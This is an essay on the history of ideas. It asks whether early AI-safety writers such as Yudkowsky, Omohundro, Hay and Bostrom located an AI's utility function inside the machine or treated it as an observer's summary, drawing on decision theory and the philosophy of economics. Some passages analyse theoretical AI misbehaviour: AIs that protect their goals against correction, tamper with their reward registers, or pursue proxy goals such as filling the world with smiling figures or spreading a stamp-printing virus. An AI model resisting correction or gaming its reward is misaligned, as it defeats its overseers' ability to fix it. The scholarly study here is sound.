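Yudkowsky doesn't name the mathematics, but he almost certainly meant the theorem that John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who compares gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. Her preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
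- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

If she meets all four, there is a utility function, on an arbitrary scale, for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

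Suppose Nadia can win a weekend in Paris, a dinner or nothing, and prefers them in that order. An observer repeatedly asks her to choose between a guaranteed dinner and a gamble that gives her either Paris or nothing.

| Chance of Paris in the gamble | Nadia's choice |
|---|---|
| 20% | dinner |
| 30% | dinner |
| 35% | either |
| 40% | gamble |
| 60% | gamble |

As with Ann's ice cream, the point of indifference gives the number: if Paris has utility 1 and nothing 0, the dinner has 0.35. This number also predicts choices she hasn't made yet. For example, she might have to choose between these:

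- Gamble G: an 80% chance of the dinner and a 20% chance of Paris.
- Gamble H: a 50% chance of Paris and a 50% chance of nothing.

1. The dinner is as good to her as a 35% chance of Paris, so by independence the observer can put that chance in place of the dinner in G.
2. G is then worth a 0.8 × 35% = 28% chance of Paris, plus the 20% it already contained, or 48% in all.
3. H offers 50%, so she should choose H.

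The expected utility of G is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48, the same number. The theorem works because all of a consistent person's gambles can be converted in this way into chances of the best outcome, and the utility of an outcome is the chance of the best outcome that the person values equally.

Yudkowsky was right that the numbers come last in this procedure, but "deciding" is partly his own interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a person with a clear intuition of which event she prefers, and compared this to feeling that one body is warmer than another before anyone can measure temperature. The theorem starts from a ranking of gambles, which an observer can infer from the person's decisions but could equally treat as a report of what she feels.

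### What the theorem leaves open

Nadia's five choices don't show how she made them. She might have imagined each prize and weighed it by its chance, followed a rule of thumb against gambling on a chance below about a third, or phoned her brother and done whatever he said. If the choices are the same, the utility function worked out from them is the same, even if her brother did the weighing.

A person can also have something like utilities in her head without making choices that fit the theorem. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain money. When both chances were cut to a quarter, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. No utility function fits both majorities. If the utility of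 nothing is 0, the first majority requires U(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × U(4,000), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Kahneman and Tversky explained such results by supposing that people give each prize a value but don't weight that value by the prize's actual probability. In a simplified version, 3,000 is worth 3 and 4,000 is worth 4. If an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.6, a certain 3,000 is preferred to an 80% chance of 4,000, by 3 to 2.4. If a 25% chance gets a weight of 0.25 and a 20% chance gets 0.22, a 20% chance of 4,000 is preferred to a 25% chance of 3,000, by 0.88 to 0.75. A mind that worked this way would consult a value for each prize every time it chose, yet an observer couldn't describe it as maximizing expected utility.

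Yudkowsky's own examples in the June message are more unusual. One is the choice between satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough) and maximizing. Another is the choice between a version of expected utility theory that allows infinite utilities and one that doesn't. Anyone who tried to make the second choice by calculating expected utilities would already be using one of the two versions. People somehow make such decisions, so he wanted a more general description of a human, as a process that outputs preferences. Expected utility would be a "breakable abstraction" from that process. He admitted that he didn't know how to define such abstractions formally.

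### Wei Dai's objection

Nine months earlier, Wei Dai, another SL4 participant, had objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that, as a first approximation, a person's "volition" could be computed by keeping her utilities and replacing her subjective probabilities with the real frequencies. Dai argued that infinitely many pairs of utilities and probabilities produce the same choices, so there is no objective way to separate a person's values from her beliefs.

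Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. An observer can explain this in at least two ways.

| Chance of rain she assumes | Benefit of the umbrella if it rains | Nuisance if it stays dry | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 0.4 |

If we rescale all her other wet-day and dry-day values by the same factors, the two explanations predict the same choices in every case. But suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a helpful machine corrects her beliefs. On the first explanation, carrying the umbrella has an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so the machine should hand it to her. On the second, carrying it has an expected loss of 1.04, so the machine should leave it at home.

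Economists usually rule out the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in any state of the world. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma notes that outcomes must then be described in great detail, so that wet clothes on a cold day may count as a different outcome from wet clothes on a warm day. The assumption may be reasonable, but the woman's choices can't confirm it.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, replied that Dai's result probably allowed too much freedom in the probabilities, which should obey Bayesian rules, though real people's follow looser ones. He warned that he was reasoning intuitively and might have the mathematics wrong. This reply doesn't help with the umbrella case, because 20% and 50% are both coherent estimates. His main answer, which he illustrated with chocolate and vanilla, was better. He would look inside people's heads as well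 as at their choices, and ask which parts have "U(x) nature" and which have "P(x) nature". He expected the parts to overlap. If the woman's brain contains an expectation of rain, that expectation could show which explanation is right.

In the same message he wrote that humans are too inconsistent to have a utility function in the strict sense, but that they do have a decision system that inconsistently relates utilities to outcomes and probabilities to actions. So he could deny in 2004 that people are expected-utility maximizers and still think that something in a person's head assigns value. Humans are therefore a weaker example than evolution for the external reading, because he thought an investigator would find an expected liking for chocolate inside a person, whereas nothing in natural selection assigns a value to dark wings.

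### Summaries of choice or states of mind?

Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether utilities are only a way of summarizing choices, and the theorem doesn't settle this. Buchak writes in *Decision Theory* that the core of the subject is a set of theorems connecting preferences to functions, which people can interpret in various ways.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) call the two main positions behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourists treat preferences, utilities and beliefs as constructs that redescribe behaviour, while mentalists take them to be real psychological phenomena. The most forceful recent behaviourists are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics" in 2008. They hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories predicting the same choices are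 the same theory. A behaviourist can point out that some statements about utility seem empty. If Nadia's utility function could just as well run from 5 to 25 as from 0 to 1, it makes no sense to ask whether she likes Paris twice as much as some other prize.

Dietrich and List answer that evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists accept electrons, which nobody observes directly, because their best theories refer to them. Since the best economic theories refer to preferences and beliefs, Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally accept these as real too.

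Dietrich and List also use an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. If the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples explains both choices, because he chooses medium over small the first time and reverses that the second time. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want the other guests to think well of him. An observer can't tell which from these choices alone, but could ask him or see what he does when he thinks nobody is watching. They conclude that there can be a fact about his reasons even when two explanations fit the same choices.

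A behaviourist could reply that some of this evidence is just more behaviour, since taking an apple alone in the kitchen is also a choice. The example shows that a set of choices may be too small to decide between two explanations. Dai's umbrella problem is harder for the behaviourist, because both explanations fit every choice but imply different ways to help the person.

Even if mentalism is right, it doesn't follow that an engineer would find a utility function in the brain. Dietrich and List explicitly reject the reduction of economics to neuroscience. They hold that if something plays the role of a preference, by motivating the agent's actions, that is good evidence that it is a mental state, whatever it is made of. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues, in a direct reply to them, that hypotheses of this kind "collapse into hypotheses about input–output dispositions",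 that is, claims about what a person would do in which circumstances. If the objection is sound, Dietrich and List's mentalism is closer to the external reading than it first appears. The claim that an investigator could find a utility function in the machinery and alter it is stronger than theirs.

The answer may also depend on what someone wants the theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Thoma's chapter helps to explain why the claim about how people ought to choose is plausible. If utility only represents preferences, the advice to maximize it amounts to a demand that the preferences fit together, and a person can meet that demand without calculating anything. In a later article, *Folk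 psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) disputes Okasha's claim about description. She thinks that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should adopt a behavioural interpretation of the preferences in their models.

Yudkowsky's position doesn't match either side exactly. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, describes the strictest behavioural view, on which there is no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers. Yudkowsky's theory of volition was about this gap. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B. One of his explanations mentions that Fred wants the box with the diamond. Another mentions only the decision Fred would have made if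 he had known where the diamond was. In the June message, Yudkowsky preferred the second approach and proposed asking what people would decide, because what they would want is a special case of what they would decide.

### Does the Friendly AI have a utility function?

So far the June message supports the external reading, but only for humans. Yudkowsky then considered a plan for Friendly AI that he called naive, which was to treat both humans and Friendly AIs as expected-utility maximizers and move the utility function from the human to the AI.

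Even the naive plan, he noted, means giving the AI the human's utility function, not telling it to satisfy whatever utility functions humans have. Suppose a man wants friends, music and interesting work, and the best life the AI can arrange gives him 70% of what he wants. An AI whose goal is to satisfy his utility function can score 100% by altering his brain so that he wants only to look at a blank wall, and then giving him one. An AI that had adopted his original function would give that life a very low score, because it contains no friends or music.

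Yudkowsky's alternative was an AI that regards its own decision process as an approximation to what "extrapolated humankind" would decide, meaning roughly what people would decide if they knew more and thought faster. He said that such an AI would not have any of the following:

- a fixed utility function that tells it to do what human utility functions say;
- a variable utility function tied to the human equivalent of utility functions;
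- a constant utility function that tells it to do what extrapolated humankind would decide.

The last item is the best evidence that he was denying the AI a utility function altogether. If he had objected only to the contents of the naive function, he could have kept the function and corrected its contents. Instead he rejected even a function that gave almost the same instruction as his own proposal. He wanted the AI's decisions to approximate humanity's decisions, rather than be a means of satisfying an external standard. Under this design, extrapolated humankind could even choose to change how the AI makes decisions, or replace the AI with something that isn't a Friendly AI.

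But he objects only to the naive plan's premise about humans, not to its premise about AIs: "humans are not expected utility maximizers". He never says that Friendly AIs aren't. He also leaves the choice between different systems for representing expected utility to extrapolated humankind, which might well choose one of them for the AI. Until then, the AI could use utilities in its planning. He therefore rules out a fixed utility function as the final authority over a Friendly AI, but not as one of its components.

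It is also weak evidence about AIs in general. A month earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had written both that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions" and that a self-modifying maximizer with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with" it. He gave the second point as a reason to look for a utility function that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. So he could deny that humans have utility functions while treating an AI's as something a programmer might want to access and change.

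However one reads the denial, Yudkowsky wasn't applying the external reading to the Friendly AI. He cared a great deal whether its utility function was fixed, variable or absent, because he was discussing how to build a Friendly AI. An observer summarizing a machine's behaviour doesn't need to care about this, provided the summary predicts what the machine does.

Other LessWrong members drew a similar line between people and machines. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the site, concedes that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences, but questions whether this is the most useful of the many possible models. It recommends utility functions as a good model for designing an AI, because designers want an AI to be predictable and to have stable preferences. Someone can hold this design ideal for AIs while regarding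 human utility as only an observer's summary.

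## Artificial minds: passages that put the utility function inside

Yudkowsky described a utility function inside a machine most plainly in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the September 2008 post about how he came to think in terms of optimization processes. The optimizer he imagined takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions. In the middle are a model, which predicts what each available action would lead to, and "the utility function over the outcomes". He wrote that such an optimizer could steer the future in any direction with the right function installed.

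This passage is hard to read as an external description, because a programmer who replaces the function in Yudkowsky's optimizer changes what it does, whereas rewriting a description of a thermostat has no effect on the thermostat. The passage also doesn't fit every optimization process, since natural selection and the Outcome Pump have no model of the future.

Yudkowsky was explaining why he came to believe that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, which he had doubted in 2001. One workable design is enough to show this, so he puts a utility function inside a possible AI without claiming that every advanced AI would have this structure.

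He came closer to an external description when he then applied the new idea to his own goal-system design from 1997. He could now see what the design "really did, to the extent it was coherent enough to be talked about". It would have turned its surroundings into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He must have worked out this target from what the design would do, because he would hardly have missed it for six years if he could simply have read it off a utility function in the design.

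### Separating the target from the model

Yudkowsky had already divided an AI into a model and a utility part in February 2004, in the exchange with Henson about paperclips. Henson doubted that a mind spread over great distances could keep agreeing with itself. Yudkowsky replied that a mind can learn everything it needs to make paperclips without conflicting with its own distant parts, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". He guessed that Henson was thinking of an algorithm, such as reinforcement on neural networks, that "doesn't cleanly separate model information and utility computation".

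Suppose half of a paperclip machine works on Mars and half on the Moon, and each half learns where to find local iron. If each half has a separate part that counts paperclips, this learning changes what the halves do but not what they count. If the machine is a network that uses the same connections to learn about iron and to count paperclips, a year of different experience might leave the halves pursuing different things.

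Henson answered that a clean split would not be enough. Two parts of an AI, several million light years apart, might each have to move a galaxy to avoid a collision, and both might choose the same direction, like two people meeting on a pavement. Yudkowsky proposed that each part consult an identical copy of a "reference mind" and give it only the information that both parts have. By then Henson had accepted a separate utility computation for the sake of argument, and they were arguing about what the parts would know.

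Yudkowsky must have meant a part of the machine, because an observer's summary has no boundary with a machine's model. He also recognized that some algorithms have no such separate part, so his message is about a choice between designs. This contrast is stronger evidence of his meaning than the term "utility function", which he used loosely in the same message when he wrote of "shared utility functions" among humans. Four months later, he told the same list that humans don't run on expected utility.

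### Goals learned in training

Hibbard wanted an AI to learn from rewards for human happiness, which it would recognize in faces, voices and body language after experts in human behaviour had trained it. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May 2003 that a happiness drug would also satisfy this goal, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He warned that the AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

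A simplified version has two AIs, one that counts happy people and one that counts smiling faces of any kind.

| Action | Happy people | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tell jokes to 10 people | 10 | 10 |
| Cure 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build a billion smiling figures | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

As long as only the first three actions are possible, both AIs cure the patients, so an observer can fit either column to everything they have done. Yudkowsky's warning requires a fact about the AI that makes one column right and the other wrong before anyone sees the difference in its behaviour.

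A defender of the external reading could reply that the right description covers what the AI would do in new conditions, as well as what it has done. That is fair, but something in the AI still has to make it build the figures when it can, and Yudkowsky attributed this to the goal that training had given it. The goal need not sit in a separate part of the machine, so this passage is stronger evidence for something internal than for a function that an engineer could remove and replace.

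Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, food, health and friends. He wrote that a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich set of values about its mother. His answer works only if learning changes what the AI values. If learning improves only its predictions, the AI will discover that health produces smiles, and later that figures produce more of them. Either way, Hibbard also described something inside a mind, since he defined intelligence by a model that predicts how behaviour will affect "values".

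Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that anyone who knows how to give an AI "any set of values" knows how to give it a set that represents humanity. He also claimed that reinforcement "emerges in a Bayesian decision system", so he thought of learning from rewards as a product of a more basic kind of decision-making. In this exchange, values are things that designers put into an AI, whether or not they get the ones they intended.

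The exchange took place about seven months before the first known use of "optimization process". A year after the exchange, when the new term was only months old, Yudkowsky gave nearly the same example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire a utility function" that tiny smiley faces all over the solar system would satisfy. The example hardly changed, which suggests that he kept the idea of a goal inside the AI when he adopted the new term. However, the word "may" limits the claim to a possible outcome for one kind of trained AI.

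Yudkowsky set out the division between values and predictions formally in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an Overcoming Bias post from November 2007. His sketch of a decision system has four elements:

- a list of possible outcomes;
- a list of possible actions;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a utility;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action.

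The system calculates the expected utility of each action from the last two. If it learns that health produces smiles, it values medicine more, but its utility for a smile stays the same. So learning in this sketch doesn't do what Hibbard expected. The utility function is a component of the system, but Yudkowsky was describing an ideal Bayesian system and acknowledged that this would be an inefficient way to make real decisions.

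### The Stamp Collecting Device

Nick Hay, a computer scientist, gave the idea the form of an algorithm in *The Stamp Collecting Device*, an article that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes at length. A stamp collector connects a device to the internet for a year. It can send and receive packets, the small units of data that computers exchange, and it contains a model of the universe. It then works as follows:

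1. For every possible sequence of packets it could send, the model predicts the state of the world at the end.
2. The device counts the stamps collected in that state.
3. It sends the sequence with the highest count.

Hay's model deals in likelihoods, so a full version would have to average the counts. With invented numbers, four of the sequences might look like this:

| Packets sent | Predicted result | Average number of stamps |
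|---|---|---|
| None | no stamps | 0 |
| Bids in online auctions | 90% chance of 200 stamps | 180 |
| Letters asking collectors for gifts | 50% chance of 4,000 stamps | 2,000 |
| A virus that makes other computers print stamps | 1% chance of 1 billion stamps | 10,000,000 |

The device sends the virus. Hay imagined a reader asking whether the device would realize that the collector didn't mean this, or would be content with 170,000 stamps. He replied that we have the complete design, and that the device "doesn't think at all". The design has no step for checking what the collector meant and no number of stamps at which the device stops.

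Hay avoided mental language even more strictly than Yudkowsky did, yet counting stamps is a step in his program. A writer could therefore reject talk of wants and second thoughts and still put a utility function inside the machine. This makes the impersonal sound of "optimization process" weaker evidence that the utility maximizer was meant as an outside description.

Nobody could build the device as described. A common maximum packet size is 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible packets of that size alone, a number with more than 3,600 digits. Hay used an ideal version of one imaginary design to show what follows from choosing actions by a single count.

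A second device could produce the same effects using an enormous list that gives, for every series of packets the first device might receive, the packet it would send next. By looking up each reply, the second device sends the same packets in the same circumstances, fills the world with the same stamps and has the same optimization power, but it contains no model and no stamp counter.

A programmer can make the first device collect coins by changing its counting step, but making the second do so means replacing its list. If that list covers only the packets that arrived in one actual year, the second device will fail when a website gives an unfamiliar reply, whereas the first would work out a new response.

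With a complete list, though, the second device is just as dangerous as the first, so the danger doesn't require a stamp counter. But Hay's reason to expect the danger does depend on the counter. Because he knew how the device chose, he could answer the reader's questions, which someone who had watched it bid in auctions for a week could not have done.

### Roko's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

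Roko, who wrote the two-state program, complained in a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening* that Yudkowsky had equated "mind" with "utility maximizing agent". He thought any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about one of a certain set of futures. That is different from having a utility function and acting to maximize its expected value. Roko said his own mind didn't do this.

Roko knew the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem but doubted that it applied to a mind that is becoming more intelligent, because the theorem starts from a fixed set of possible states. If a mind ranks outcomes by how many souls they save and then learns that there are no souls, it can't use that ranking to compare outcomes in its new description of the world, even if its old choices were consistent.

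He also had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become utility maximizers. And even if such a maximizer is easy to describe mathematically, he argued, that is no reason to build one. "Yes, it is a nice hammer," he wrote, "but let's not get carried away." His concern was that human values might not fit the formalism.

Yudkowsky answered that it should be obvious from his other posts "that I do not regard humans as expected utility maximizers". He added that not all minds are good optimizers, and that humans in particular are "hacks". He also said that some problems in Friendly AI, such as preserving individual self-determination, are hard to interpret in terms of maximizing expected utility. One difficulty may be that if an AI can predict the effect of everything it says to a person, and then picks the outcome it ranks highest, it has in effect made the person's decision.

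In this reply, Yudkowsky rejects equating minds with maximizers, but he doesn't take back the utility function that the post gives the optimizer. He ended the discussion of the point with "Still, the insight is the insight," and didn't answer Roko's claim about self-modification. His remark about self-determination again suggests that he didn't think a utility function was the right tool for every part of Friendly AI, though he was talking about a problem for designers, not about what advanced AIs in general would contain.

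Later comments under the post include an open defence of the external reading. One commenter called expected utility maximization a powerful framework for modelling all intelligent agents, including humans. Another compared it to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and said that both break down "when you actually need to understand the inner workings" of an agent. A reply likened this to complaining that microeconomics breaks down at the level of cells, which it was never meant to explain. So in 2008 some readers already treated utility as a model of behaviour, even though the post described it as part of the machine.

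### Omohundro's argument

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued for the claim about self-modification that Roko doubted. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that certain tendencies would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless something counteracted them. He gave a short version in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis and later approved a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Its steps rely on different readings of "utility function":

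1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal. Omohundro didn't care whether it used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. An external description is enough for this step.
2. Improving its own software or hardware helps the system for the rest of its existence, but a change that alters its goals could spoil everything it does afterwards. So it has reason to study itself and make its goals clear. Programmers may have left them "buried, encoded in an algorithm". This step needs a system that reasons about its future but not yet a utility function inside it.
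3. Goals can conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each is worth, and a utility function can encode the answer. Here the function becomes a candidate for an internal component.
4. By the expected utility theorem, an agent must behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. This is an external description of a consistent agent.
5. A self-improving system will try to remove its own inconsistencies where the cost isn't too high. This is the design ideal, as something the system approaches.
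6. The system represents its utility function explicitly and protects it. This step requires an internal component.

The exploitation in step 4 does not require another agent. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, she spends $300 travelling from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Competitors in business or nature put pressure only on weaknesses they have found, but Omohundro thought an AI that could examine its own structure would look for all its possible weaknesses.

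The theorem does not lead from step 4 to step 6. A system that used a list, like the second stamp device, could behave exactly as if it maximized expected utility. Omohundro's reason for an explicit function comes from step 2. Later versions of the system will make changes too, and those changes will serve its present goals only if the goals are clear. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) repeats this reasoning and describes a drive of such systems "to represent their utility functions explicitly". Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a later argument, inspired partly by Omohundro, which concludes only that advanced AIs will behave as if they maximize expected utility. That conclusion fits the external reading, but it leaves out Omohundro's argument for an explicit function, which conflicts with that reading.

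#### Why a system would protect its utility function

Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Before the change, the agent can predict that its future self would burn books, which is terrible by its present values. An agent best serves its present utility function by continuing to pursue it, "not some other utility", as Omohundro put it.

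Whether an agent would change its utility function depends on which function it uses to judge the future. Suppose its present function gives one point for each book saved, and it could switch to a function that gives a million points whatever happens.

| Choice | Books saved | Points by the present function | Points by the function it would then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
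| Switch | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent keeps its function, while an agent that judges the future by whatever function it will have later switches and abandons its original goal. The two might behave identically until one of them gets access to its own code. Whether a system protects its goals therefore depends on how it calculates, which a summary of its past behaviour may not reveal.

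Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which he said arise because a utility function has a physical form. One is a strange function that gives points for the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Another is a function so large that the system gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose a rival would gain by taking 10 units from a system, and the system would lose another 15 by retaliating, so the rival doesn't believe it will. If the system openly adds 20 points for retaliation to its utility function, retaliation becomes worthwhile, the rival stays away and the system keeps its 10 units.

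These exceptions are among the strongest evidence that Omohundro meant the utility function to be a component of the machine, at least by this stage of his argument. An observer's description would take up no space in the machine, and the machine couldn't show it to a rival.

He made a similar distinction about a chess robot that records its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can increase the number and stop playing. If the function refers to games actually won, changing the register gains it nothing. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes a similar case, an AI that aims at presses of a "reward button" and fills the solar system with ever larger numbers for its total reward. Someone watching either machine during normal operation might not know which utility function it had.

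#### Objections to the argument

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, separated a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, from a strong one, that it very probably would. They thought Omohundro had given strong evidence for the weak claim, since each step makes the system better at achieving its original goal. For the strong claim they found several gaps:

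- No real system can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it can get only part of the benefit of becoming rational.
- A maximizer sacrifices anything that its function omits. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values might reasonably avoid writing them down as a function, in case it loses some of them for good.
- An agent may be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. Humans buy unnecessary warranties but don't keep paying for the same circular trip.
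- Agents in a group may agree to give up some individual rationality so that they can live together.

They also pointed to humans, many of whom show little interest in becoming more rational. A commenter replied that someone who trades rationality for pleasure is giving up a means for an end, like a worker who spends wages on a trip to Tahiti. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the worker has a utility function or would want one.

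The second gap weakens step 6 the most. Omohundro expected a system with buried goals to make them explicit to protect them, but making them explicit could itself damage them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested that the argument might still be useful as an account of simplified agents, much as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. On that interpretation, the utility maximizer is an ideal case, and a designer can ask how a particular AI would differ from it. Omohundro claimed more than this, because he was arguing about what almost every sufficiently powerful AI would become.

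### Two papers from 2012

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) said explicitly that they meant a future goal architecture "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". They contrasted this with the reinforcement learners of their day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. They thought such a learner might tamper with its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself.

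Muehlhauser and Helm also used a broader term, "optimization power", which they defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments and applied to any agent, "human, animal, machine, or otherwise". They preferred "machine superoptimizer" to "machine superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with honesty and modesty. Their paper therefore applies the language of optimization even to creatures whose preferences they called incoherent, but treats the utility function as part of a particular architecture. This contradicts premise 4 of the argument for the external reading, that the utility-maximizer picture adds nothing to "optimization process".

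Muehlhauser and Helm's examples depend on the exact content of the function. If programmers define pleasure by its current neurological description, the machine might use drugs or surgery to attach pleasure to every human sensation. If they define it as any reward signal, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds and maximize their reward signals. Since Muehlhauser and Helm specified the architecture in advance, the paper is evidence about the AI they were discussing, but only weak evidence that they expected every advanced AI to have such a function.

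Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it can have, so a brilliant machine might pursue something trivial. He noted that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, these may need to be "functionally integrated" with its decision processes. This requirement is internal but loose, since implicit goals could meet it as well as a list of utilities could.

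Bostrom also considered a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He offered "optimization process" as the more neutral term for such a system, which would satisfy his thesis as long as someone could build it to pursue any given goal. This supports the view that the term leaves a machine's internal structure open. But he was discussing what is logically possible, not predicting that future AIs would be like this.

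Bostrom's second thesis is that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including keeping their final goals unchanged. The reasoning follows Omohundro's, although Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people who fill in tax returns don't normally have a drive to do so. The thesis requires agents to reason from their goals to useful means, but not to store those goals as numbers.

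Bostrom mentions a stored utility function when he lists reasons for an agent to change its goals. One reason is that storing or processing part of the function uses resources. If a part takes up memory worth 0.001 units and has a one-in-a-million chance of ever bringing a benefit of 100 units, its expected benefit is only 0.0001 units, so the agent does better to delete it. Unlike the rest of his argument, this exception applies only to agents that contain such a function.

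## Whether the choice of words shows what the writers meant

Yudkowsky denied that humans maximize expected utility, but he also described an optimizer with a utility function in the middle. A reader could dismiss that description as imprecise if the rest of his vocabulary showed that he thought of utility as an outside description. The numbered argument for the external reading is meant to show this from the vocabulary alone.

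### The four premises

Premise 1 is that the early texts call evolution, markets and minds optimization processes. They clearly use the term for evolution and minds, and the argument does not depend on markets.

Premise 2 is that none of these has an explicit utility function. Evolution doesn't have one, and human minds don't in the strict sense, though Yudkowsky expected an investigator to find likings for chocolate and vanilla inside them.

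Premise 3, that the texts apply the term to AI in the same sense, is probably true. In January 2004 Yudkowsky compared the speeds of natural selection and intelligence as optimization processes, which makes sense only if both do the same sort of thing. What they have in common is the kind of result they produce. But the more strictly a term describes results, the less we can learn from it about mechanisms. For example, a kettle and a microwave oven both boil water, in the same sense of "boil", but we can't work out from this how either one heats it.

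Premise 4, that the utility-maximizer picture adds nothing to calling an AI an optimization process, is false. An observer needs a utility function, not just a ranking, to judge choices between gambles. Hay's stamp device and the architecture in Muehlhauser and Helm's paper also have a component that some optimization processes lack.

Without premise 4, the other premises leave open whether an AI would contain a utility function, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. If Yudkowsky had thought the utility function inside the machine was essential, he might have picked a name that mentioned it. He picked "optimization process", which also fits evolution. This choice is some evidence of what he had in mind, but its strength depends on what else could have led him to the same name.

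### Reading a doctrine out of scattered remarks

Historians of political thought have argued for decades about how to infer what an author meant from their words. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner criticized scholars who "discover" a doctrine in an old book because of "some chance similarity of terminology".

One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, who wrote in the fourteenth century about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators argued over whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom depends on keeping these roles apart. Skinner thought this debate was meaningless. The doctrine goes back to a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody proposed until some two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius took his remarks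 from Aristotle and wasn't discussing political freedom.

Skinner also objected to scholars who expect every major writer to have a doctrine on every standard topic. These scholars turn passing remarks into a theory, or blame the writer for failing to provide one, although "failing presupposes trying". He complained too that scholars play down changes of mind. John Locke defended an authoritarian position in his earliest political works, but people call him a liberal because of what he believed in his fifties.

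Skinner himself asks what an author, writing at a particular time for a particular audience, could have intended to communicate. He took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that understanding a statement requires knowing what the speaker was doing in making it, such as warning, informing or joking. Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, illustrates this with Machiavelli's advice that princes must learn when not to be virtuous. The words are easy to understand, but a reader who knows only Machiavelli's text can't tell that he was attacking the moral conventions of other advice books for princes.

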